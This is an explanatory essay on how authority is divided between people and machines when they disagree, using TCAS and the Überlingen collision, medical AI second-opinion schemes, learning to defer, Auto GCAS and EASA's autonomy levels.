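| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent; the captain obeys | |
| 29 | Crew continues down | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent; the captain obeys | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent | Doesn't hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; crew continues down | | |
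| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling the Tupolev's crew to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated the order to descend and said the other aircraft was on the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left. The controller believed the problem was solved and turned back to the delayed flight. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

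The BFU found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. It also found that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

The accident is therefore weaker evidence of the machine's superior judgement than people often assume. The controller's order was workable, but it conflicted with the order from TCAS, which was also workable. TCAS had no access to the controller's instructions. The controller's screen did not show TCAS's orders, and the controller did not know about them.

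TCAS also had a flaw. It kept ordering the Boeing to descend towards an aircraft that was also descending. Engineers had already developed a software change to fix this. In a later simulation, the change reversed the orders in time, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the reversal. A later version of TCAS included the change.

According to the FAA, investigators concluded that the Tupolev and Boeing crews had each followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev crew's manual described following the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, although another passage prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS order. The Boeing operator's training drew on clear American guidance to follow TCAS.

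### The 2001 near miss and the rule that followed

Something very similar had happened 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller in Japan meant to tell Japan Airlines Flight 958 to descend but gave the order to Flight 907, another Japan Airlines aircraft. TCAS instructed Flight 907 to climb and Flight 958 to descend. The captain of Flight 907 followed the controller, the crew of Flight 958 followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. Flight 907 swerved clear only when the aircraft were in sight of each other, and they passed about 135 metres apart. The manoeuvre injured 100 people, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived.

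This case is better evidence for the machine's judgement, because the controller's order was a plain mistake. It also shows a person averting a danger that people had created. But the Japanese aircraft met in daylight. The BFU concluded that at Überlingen, darkness and a closing speed of about 365 metres per second left neither crew able to avoid the other by sight.

In a report published 11 days after the Überlingen collision, Japan's investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to stress the importance of following TCAS over a conflicting instruction. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (August 2002) urged governments to make sure their airlines' manuals and training stressed this. ICAO's training guidance had advised following TCAS in such cases since 1997, because a controller may not know about a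 TCAS order and may contradict it. But other official documents were vaguer, and one told pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict.

The revised rules that ICAO adopted in November 2003 require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or the ground ahead take priority over TCAS. UK law also requires pilots to follow TCAS over the controller, as set out in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

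TCAS takes priority over the controller only briefly. In *ACAS Bulletin 22*, Drozdowski reminds pilots that they must obey the controller until TCAS issues a resolution advisory. Some had ignored controllers after only a traffic advisory, or after seeing another aircraft on the TCAS display. Once the danger has passed, pilots must follow the controller's instructions again.

EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, described a case in which the rule of following TCAS over the controller worked. A controller told a Boeing 737 to climb immediately to avoid an Airbus A320, and TCAS then ordered the 737 to descend and the A320 to climb. Both crews followed TCAS and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Pilots still follow TCAS orders inaccurately in about a quarter of cases. Airbus offers an autopilot that can fly the ordered manoeuvre itself.

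### Why the rule suits TCAS

TCAS only has to determine whether each aircraft should go up or down, and nearly everything relevant to that decision is in the distances, altitudes and speeds it measures. A pilot will therefore rarely have important information that TCAS lacks. The rule lists the most important exceptions in advance, such as a stall or the ground ahead, so a pilot who departs from TCAS because of a stall warning is still following the rule. TCAS can still fail if another aircraft reports the wrong altitude or someone fakes the radio signals, but safety studies estimate that it makes the airspace three to five times safer.

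A crew that gets an order 35 seconds before the closest point also has too little time to discuss it usefully with a controller. The controller's information may be older than TCAS's, too. TCAS updated its estimate every second, whereas Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, in which time the two aircraft closed by more than 4 kilometres. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but thought that in this situation they have "no better basis" for it than TCAS.

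The strongest reason to follow TCAS is that it gives the two crews paired orders, and this reason holds even if the machine is no more accurate than the pilot. A pilot who has found a slightly better escape route should still follow TCAS, because the other crew is relying on them to do so. Drivers keep to one side of the road for the same reason. Under this rule, the pilot in command also remains responsible for avoiding a collision.

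Bleed-detection software also has a fairly narrow task, but a radiologist who disagrees with it usually has minutes to look again, and no other hospital is acting on the assumption that the radiologist will follow it. The case for following the software therefore depends only on its record.

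## The view that disagreement should go to a second person or a safe default

On this view, when a person and a machine disagree, someone else should look at the case, or the organisation should take a precaution, before anyone acts on either answer. The disagreement is a sign that the case may be harder than usual. Errors are more common when the two disagree, as in the 1,000 cases, so a hospital that can double-check only some of its cases should start with the disputed ones.

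### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), Kempt and Nagel, two ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, proposed a version of this view for medical diagnosis. A doctor makes a diagnosis, and an AI system then assesses the same patient. If the two diagnoses match, the doctor goes ahead. If they conflict, the doctor must ask another doctor. Kempt and Nagel call this the rule of disagreement.

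Their argument starts from how two doctors settle a dispute. Each regards the other as a competent judge, so a conflicting opinion should make both less confident. They can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree that they need more evidence.

A doctor can't discuss a disagreement with diagnostic software, because it doesn't respond to objections. The doctor has to either stand behind the software's diagnosis without being able to explain it, or reject a source with a good record without being able to say where it went wrong. Kempt and Nagel think this puts an unfair burden of proof on the doctor and makes it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. A second doctor can discuss the case and share responsibility for the diagnosis.

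They think software that explains itself would help only a little. Some tools show which features of an image most influenced the output, but these are correlations, and the doctor still has to work out what they mean medically. They also think doctors should not be able to adjust the software's settings after a disagreement, because a doctor might keep adjusting them until the software agreed.

Kempt and Nagel also offer an analogy in which a doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague sends back a conflicting diagnosis, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. They say the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This is a good reason to ask a third doctor if one is available. But if none is, and the colleague was right far more often than the first doctor,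 the patient might reasonably prefer the colleague's diagnosis.

The rule works only if the doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel admit that doctors may be tempted to look at the machine's answer first and fit their own to it. Agreement between the two would then not confirm the diagnosis. One remedy they suggest is software that responds only after the doctor has proposed a diagnosis.

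The proposal is less clear about who decides if the second doctor sides with the machine and the first remains unconvinced. In the blog post, the second doctor breaks the tie, which suggests that the first has to give way. But in the original article, the physician in charge settles on the final diagnosis, and Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, also reads the proposal as keeping that physician in charge. On that reading, the second doctor only advises, and the first can still overrule both the second doctor and the machine.

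### Whether agreement needs checking too

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that the rule treats agreement as settling the matter. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence. They can find this out by talking to each other, but a doctor can't find out why the software agreed. Jongsma and Sand conclude that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, so the rule should require another doctor in both cases. Using the software would then slow diagnosis, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

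Agreement is stronger evidence than this objection implies. In the 1,000 cases, the person alone was right 80% of the time, but 97% of the time when the machine agreed. Agreement is therefore a good reason for more confidence, even if nobody knows how the machine reached its answer. Rechecking all 740 cases where they agreed could correct at most 20 errors.

But the 97% holds only if the person and the machine make independent errors. Suppose their accuracies stay the same but they are both wrong in 60 cases. They then agree in 820 cases and are right in 760 of them, or 93%, and the rule lets all 60 shared errors through. A hospital could find out how common such errors are by sending a random sample of agreed cases to another doctor.

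### The hybrid confirmation tree

Kempt and Nagel defend their rule mainly on grounds of responsibility. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested whether a similar procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, makes decisions more accurate. A person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person makes the final judgement.

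Let pH be the chance that a person is right and pAI the chance that the AI is right. If both people are equally accurate and all errors are independent, then

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1−pAI)pH + (1−pH)pAI·pH

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, so nobody needs a tie-breaker. In the second term, the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the person. In the third, the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI.

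With the figures from the 1,000 cases (pH = 0.8 and pAI = 0.9), the terms come to 0.720 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928. The tree gets 92.8% of cases right, compared with 90% for the machine alone, and needs a tie-breaker in 26% of them. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would get 89.6% right and take an average of 2.32 human judgements per case, compared with 1.26 for the tree.

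A tie-breaker who is right 80% of the time can improve on a machine that is right 90% of the time, because the tie-breaker sees only disputed cases, and the machine is right in just 69% of those. If the tie-breaker finds these cases no harder than others, they settle 208 of the 260 disputes correctly, while following the machine every time would settle 180 correctly.

Comparing the formula with pAI shows when the tree beats the machine alone:

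(pH / (1−pH))² > pAI / (1−pAI)

For people who are right 80% of the time, the left side is 16, so the tree beats any machine that is less than about 94% accurate. With a more accurate machine, a human tie-breaker makes the results worse.

### How the tree did on real judgements

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, detecting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

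The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers, who hadn't seen the advice, agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Tie-breakers did worse when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer in only 47% of those disputes, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

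On average, the AI was right in about 210 disputes per 1,000 cases and wrong in about 130. Multiplying these numbers by the percentages above gives a rough comparison.

| Who settles the dispute | Correct when the AI is right (of 210) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 130) | Total correct (of 340) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Tie-breaker | 149 | 61 | 210 |
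| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |

On these averages, the tie-breakers did much better than people taking advice, which is the usual arrangement, but no better than the AI alone. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with the machine alone on six datasets, and the tree did worse in all six. It did beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

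The formula is too optimistic because people and machines share errors, as with the Stockholm head scans. This helps explain why tie-breakers caught fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. People also tend to make the same mistakes as other people, so a tie-breaker may repeat the first person's error. In the 1,000 cases, the tree beats the machine only if the tie-breaker is right in at least 69% of the disputes.

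The tie-breaker's skill matters a great deal. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by how well they did without AI. Pairing the weakest third with a tie-breaker from the strongest third made them 17 points more accurate than AI advice did. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, people at every level did slightly worse than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first judgement and save its senior doctors for disputes.

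Explaining the AI's advice didn't usually close the gap. In 16 further comparisons, people also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews. Without help, people were right only 51% of the time on that task, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With those accuracies, the formula gives the tree only 69%, so the company would do much better to follow the AI.

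Nobody in these studies served as a tie-breaker. Berger and colleagues simulated the trees by combining the AI's answers with judgements that people had already made without its help. A real tie-breaker would probably know the case was disputed, which could make them more careful. They might also learn which answer came from a senior colleague and hesitate to contradict it.

Another difference is that Kempt and Nagel want the two doctors to discuss the case, while the tie-breaker in the tree is valuable because they judge the case without influence from either side. A hospital could ask the second doctor to record a judgement before any discussion, but if the discussion changed the doctor's mind, it would still have to choose which judgement counts.

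### Mammography screening in Germany

Germany's breast cancer screening programme already has a procedure for disagreements between people. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the programme calls the woman back for more tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, in which 12 screening sites added AI to this procedure. The study covered about 460,000 women, and at least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious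 area and prompted them to reconsider.

The safety net sends the disagreement back to the same radiologist, so it isn't a tie-breaker. Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. If every disagreement had to go to a second person, another radiologist would also have had to consider the 1,156 rejected alerts. Sending them all to consensus conferences would have added at most 4% to the 32,341 conferences already held for women in the AI group. That is little extra work for a further check in a programme that already has a tie-breaking procedure.

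Disagreements in the other direction were more common and far less likely to reveal cancer. In 8,032 examinations that the software tagged as normal, at least one radiologist was suspicious enough to trigger a conference. The programme recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Following the software every time would have spared 1,885 women a needless recall but missed those 20 cancers.

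Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment, and recall rates were similar. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the study wasn't a randomised trial. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI. The results also don't isolate the effect of the safety net. The "normal" tags were visible from the start, and radiologists spent less time on tagged examinations, so their first judgements weren't fully independent of the AI.

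A screening programme could go further and let AI replace one of the two readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation of this using Google's mammography system and past NHS scans. Reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. When researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold for flagging scans as suspicious. A badly set threshold could send the tie-breakers too many false alarms or leave real disagreements undetected.

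### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, so one person's agreement with the machine isn't enough. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's recitals allow one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint lock on a door.

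The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. It could therefore exclude some of the uses where a false match has the most serious consequences, such as a wrongful arrest.

This arrangement gives each person a veto. Suppose each reviewer would confirm 10% of the software's false matches and 95% of its true ones. If their errors are independent, two reviewers together confirm only 1% of the false matches, but also only about 90% of the true ones. The second reviewer is worth having if wrongly stopping someone is much worse than missing a match. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers look at the same blurred photograph, or if each assumes that the other will check carefully.

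Berger and colleagues show that an organisation can adjust the tree to reduce either false alarms or missed cases. If it sets the AI to call every case negative, two people must say "yes" for a positive result. If it sets the AI to call every case positive, one person's "yes" is enough. Settings in between give a range of compromises.

### Safe defaults

If nobody can resolve the disagreement in time, an organisation may still be able to limit the harm with a safe default, such as stopping the machine, delaying the decision or ordering another test. The redesigned MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, switches itself off when its two sensors disagree. In German breast screening, the default for a persistent suspicion is a recall for tests such as ultrasound or MRI, which can provide evidence that neither the radiologists nor the software had.

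Even a good default has drawbacks. In PRAIM's AI group, about 18% of recalled women had cancer, so most recalls caused worry and further tests for women without cancer. A default can also decide the dispute in practice. If a bank holds a payment whenever its clerk and its fraud software disagree, either of them can stop the payment alone. This rule makes sense if sending money to a thief is much worse than paying a genuine bill a day late.

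A rough calculation can show whether a further test is worthwhile. Following the machine in the disputed cases from the earlier example gives the wrong answer 31% of the time. Suppose a further test would cut this to 5%. The test is worth doing if its drawbacks, including the harm from delay, add up to less than 26% of the harm from a wrong decision. Delay may do far more harm to a patient having a stroke than to a stable patient, for whom it may do almost none.

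### When there is no safe default

Pozzi and colleagues describe a case in which every option is risky. A 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding in the gut has a small blood clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Blood thinners could cause a serious bleed. The clot could become dangerous if left untreated, though monitoring may look like the safe default because it involves doing less.

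Asking a second doctor may not help either. It delays treatment, which works best when started promptly. The second doctor might also recommend something else, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving the hospital with three opinions. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the first doctor could instead treat the AI's answer as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps settle on a short course of blood thinners. That may be sensible for this patient, but many disagreements have no middle option. For example, a pilot can't safely compromise by flying level if TCAS says to climb and a controller says to descend.

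An organisation therefore also has to decide in advance who prevails when there is no tie-breaker and no safe default. Kempt and Nagel accept that the need for care can justify letting laypeople use a diagnostic system where no doctors are available. In a companion paper, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) leave the decision to the doctor where there is only one. The doctor has a "prerogative to be wrong", but must be able to give reasons for rejecting the machine's diagnosis, as they would for a colleague's.

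## The view that authority should depend on the case

On this view, whether a person or a machine has final authority should depend on the kind of decision, and an organisation should settle beforehand which has it for each kind. Aviation already has such a rule for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft. Pilots follow TCAS over the air traffic controller only while it is issuing an instruction to climb or descend.

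One reason for the view is that humans are more accurate at some tasks and machines at others. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing an AI system's answer. The clinicians were more accurate in three studies and the AI in four. Five of the studies used simulated AI, so they are weak evidence about real products. In the two that used real products, the clinicians were slightly more accurate, by 79% to 78% on spinal X-rays and 77% to 73% on videos of bowel lesions.

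Campagner and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg that a rule for combining two parties' answers generally can't be more accurate than both parties if it uses only their overall accuracy. To do better, the rule has to use information about the case.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange calls the alternative to preemptionism, in which users weigh the machine's output together with their own reasons, "total evidence" deference. In practice, the user defers by default to a machine that has proved more reliable, and Lange lists four conditions for withholding or reconsidering that deference:

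- the question lies outside the area in which the machine has been validated;
- there is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it;
- the user has independent reasons that the machine plausibly didn't consider.

For example, a radiologist might stop deferring to bleed-detection software on a newborn's scan if its makers had tested the software only on adults. The radiologist might also stop if the software kept mistaking calcium deposits for blood, if an equally reliable colleague read the scan differently, or if the patient had just had brain surgery that the software had no record of.

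When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, so in ordinary cases the result is the same as under preemptionism. But the user has to keep thinking about the case to notice an exception, which Lange expects will preserve people's skills. The view also gives a reason for human oversight based on accuracy rather than on a moral claim about who ought to be in charge.

A hospital can apply the first two conditions largely in advance, by listing the scans the software is validated for and its known faults. The last condition is harder to apply, because only the radiologist can judge on the spot whether the machine lacks a fact. This is the broken-leg problem again, and people tend to find too many exceptions. Lange suggests the user could instead give the machine the missing fact and ask for an updated answer. That would help, provided the machine doesn't simply agree with the user.

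The condition about a conflicting authority requires the user to stop deferring but does not specify whose answer to follow. A hospital would still need a tie-breaker or a safe default.

### Blood thinners for a 75-year-old

Pozzi and colleagues accept that deference, overruling and second opinions are each sometimes right, but reject all three as general policies. Their main example is a 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding, who arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has a small clot in the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but very small ones may not always need treatment, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

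The hypothetical AI system has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians. It recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that worked best for similar patients. The doctor, Parker, prefers monitoring because the patient is stable and afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience with them.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that deferring to the system would ignore what Parker learned at the bedside, while overruling it completely would discard a useful warning that the clot may need treatment. A second opinion takes time and may produce a third recommendation. They add that official guidelines require that doctors be able to overrule AI but rarely specify when they should.

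Pozzi and colleagues suggest asking what the disagreement is about. The doctor and the system may differ over the evidence they have, the weight they give it, or values. Here both recommendations are cautious, but the system's guards against the clot and Parker's against bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues regard the compromise, a short course of blood thinners, as using the system's advice without either obeying or overruling it.

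But Parker still decides how much the advice counts, so the person has the final authority. A compromise isn't always safer, because a short course could expose the patient to some risk of bleeding and still leave the clot undertreated.

Pozzi and colleagues also think a standard procedure for all disagreements would be a mistake. They therefore accept that authority should depend on the case, but reject deciding beforehand who should have it. This leaves a lot to the doctor's discretion, with the same risk of too many exceptions.

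A hospital could still use their distinctions to set a rule in advance. If the machine lacks a fact, the doctor adds it and runs the machine again. If the doctor and the machine read the same scan differently, the hospital follows whichever has the better record on such scans, or repeats the test. If the doctor and the machine agree on the facts but weigh the risks differently, the patient chooses. To apply this rule, the doctor has to know why the machine disagrees, and Pozzi and colleagues warn that this gets harder as systems draw on more kinds of data.

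### Learning to defer

In another approach, called learning to defer, developers use past cases to train a system both to answer questions and to recognise which ones it should hand to a person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed it in 2018.

The training data contain the correct answer to each past case and the answer a person gave. If the system answers a case, its score depends on its own errors. If it hands the case over, its score depends on the person's. Training aims to minimise the total over all cases of

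(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss

where s is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't, and "loss" measures how bad an error is. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to hand over a case whenever the person is more likely to get it right. This is different from handing over every case the machine is unsure about. On a very blurred scan, for example, the machine may be unsure but the person may be even less reliable.

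Only one party answers each case, so the two never openly disagree. The system settles the question of authority before a disagreement can arise.

To see what this can achieve, suppose the 1,000 cases from earlier consist of 800 routine cases and 200 unusual ones, with the following accuracies.

| | Routine (800) | Unusual (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95% (760 right) | 70% (140 right) | 900 |
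| Person | 78% (624 right) | 88% (176 right) | 800 |
| Better party for each kind | Machine (760 right) | Person (176 right) | 936 |

Giving each kind of case to whichever party judges it better raises accuracy from the machine's 90% to 93.6%, and the person has to judge only 200 cases. Sending every disagreement to an equally skilled tie-breaker would give about 93.2% if all errors were independent, but people would have to make about 1,268 judgements.

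These results assume perfect sorting. Each unusual case that goes to the person adds 0.18 correct answers on average (88% minus 70%), while each routine case that goes to the person by mistake loses 0.17 (95% minus 78%). If the misplaced cases are otherwise typical of their kind, then

cases right = 900 + 0.18 × unusual cases handed over − 0.17 × routine cases handed over

If the system misclassifies one in five cases of each kind, it hands over 160 unusual cases and 160 routine ones. The total is then 901.6, so almost all of the gain is lost. At an error rate of about 21%, no gain remains. Handing over 200 cases at random gives 880, which is worse than using the machine alone.

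Small sorting errors do so much damage because routine cases are four times as common. Finding the best handover rule is also computationally infeasible in general, according to a result by Giovanni De Toni and co-authors that Campagner and colleagues cite, so developers have to settle for approximations.

A system can also hand over part of a case to a person. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had language models score all of them. These scores, combined with human judgements on just three aspects, predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as human judgements on all ten.

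Tan and colleagues' method picks aspects on which human judgements vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, provided that variation affects the final score. A large gap between the person and the machine isn't enough. If an AI always marks clarity two points too high but ranks papers as people would, a simple correction fixes it. In this study, choosing aspects by the size of the disagreement did substantially worse. But they used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, which probably made the predictions look better than they would be in practice.

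### When the person and the machine share information

The best arrangement also depends on how much of the machine's information the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one positive result is available, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both results are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

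If both rely on the same image and always make the same mistakes, the second positive result adds nothing, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the results as independent would put it at 83%, a mistake called correlation neglect. This is a particular danger for Lange's proposal, because a user who weighs the machine's answer together with their own reasons may count the same evidence twice.

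Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake while estimating a number. They measure the quality of each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher precision means smaller errors. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew at the start, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, the expected squared error of a person who uses the AI is

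1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The second term is the penalty for overlap. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has 60% of the AI's information. The formula then gives these errors.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 |

The weakest AI makes the person's judgements slightly worse, so an employer would do better not to show the person its answer. With the middle AI, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. With the strongest AI, the person does better than they would alone but worse than the AI, so the AI should decide.

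More generally, the AI always helps if the overlap is below half. Above half, it helps only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in this example. If the overlap were above 75% here, the combination would never be best, and authority should pass straight from the person to the AI once the AI became more precise than the person.

Someone who allowed correctly for the evidence they share with the AI would never do worse with its answer than without it. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to recognise shared evidence and designing AI systems to predict what people miss. They leave measuring the overlap in real workplaces to later research, and the exact thresholds depend on their model's assumptions.

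### A fighter jet that takes control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on some US fighter jets transfers authority according to how much time is left to avoid a crash. Flying into the ground causes about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out in a tight turn. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers had tried six warning systems on the F-16 without reducing the accident rate. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond, and conscious pilots got so many early warnings that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

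Auto GCAS can fly the recovery itself. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system uses satellite navigation and the aircraft's motion sensors to find its position on the map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started pulling up now, and compares that path with the highest ground ahead.

In test flights, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from hitting the ground, so the engineers made the system wait until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. This is too late for a pilot to save the aircraft but early enough for the computer to do so. The system shows converging arrows on the pilot's display and sounds a warning. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

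The pilot can disable the system, which also has an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. A conscious pilot can also pull up harder than the system does. The first pilot the system saved, during a steep attack dive in 2014, pulled 7 g and recovered much higher than the system would have alone.

Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked its aims. Above all, it must do no harm, for example by exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere with the pilot's flying, and preventing collisions comes third. Under this ranking, the pilot gets the benefit of the doubt until almost the last moment, because a dive at the ground may be part of an attack on a target, whereas a pilot has no good reason to hit the ground.

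In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and was less than four seconds from impact. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin adding it to two of its jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

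Like MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, Auto GCAS can move the controls without the pilot's permission. But it warns the pilot, intervenes briefly and hands control back. It depends on accurate position data and an accurate map, and it doesn't detect other aircraft, so its climb could in principle cause a mid-air collision. AFRL has developed a combined system to prevent collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. According to AFRL, the system was nearly ready around 2021, but the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions.

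### Europe's levels of AI authority

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation, uses a six-level scale to describe how authority is divided between human and machine.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full |
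| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The scale requires a developer to state, before anyone uses a system, how much authority it will have. At levels 1A to 2A, the person prevails in a disagreement. At 2B, where the person and the system share authority, someone still has to specify which prevails and when. Deciding whether a system deserves its level takes evidence about its performance, which the scale doesn't provide. The 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, leaving the most autonomous systems for later.

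### Who draws the boundaries

Whoever sorts the cases effectively decides whose judgement prevails. If a radiologist can declare any scan unusual and take it over, the radiologist still has final authority over every scan. If the software does the sorting, it may keep cases in which it is very confident but wrong. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because a computer can calculate the boundary at which it takes over from the pilot. Whether a patient is unusual is much harder to measure.

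The people who set a boundary can also get it wrong for years. Shapiro reports that Auto GCAS was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a military doctor and pilot, found that the analysis had left out the aircraft's flight hours, so it couldn't give accident rates. With the hours included, the case for the system was clear, but F-16s in service didn't begin to get it until 2014.

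Narrower categories don't necessarily help. A hospital could divide its scans by age, injury and type of scanner, but it would then have few past cases in each group. If a radiologist gets about 80% of 50 cases right, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show reliably whether the radiologist or the software is better. With 1,000 cases, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

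Boundaries also go out of date. Suppose an update raises the machine's accuracy on the 200 unusual cases from 70% to 92%. The old rule still sends them to the person and gets 936 cases right, but the machine alone would now get 944, so a rule that used to add 36 correct answers now loses eight. The reverse could happen if a new scanner made the machine less accurate. Overlap can change too, for instance when an AI system gets a new sensor or people start looking at different evidence.

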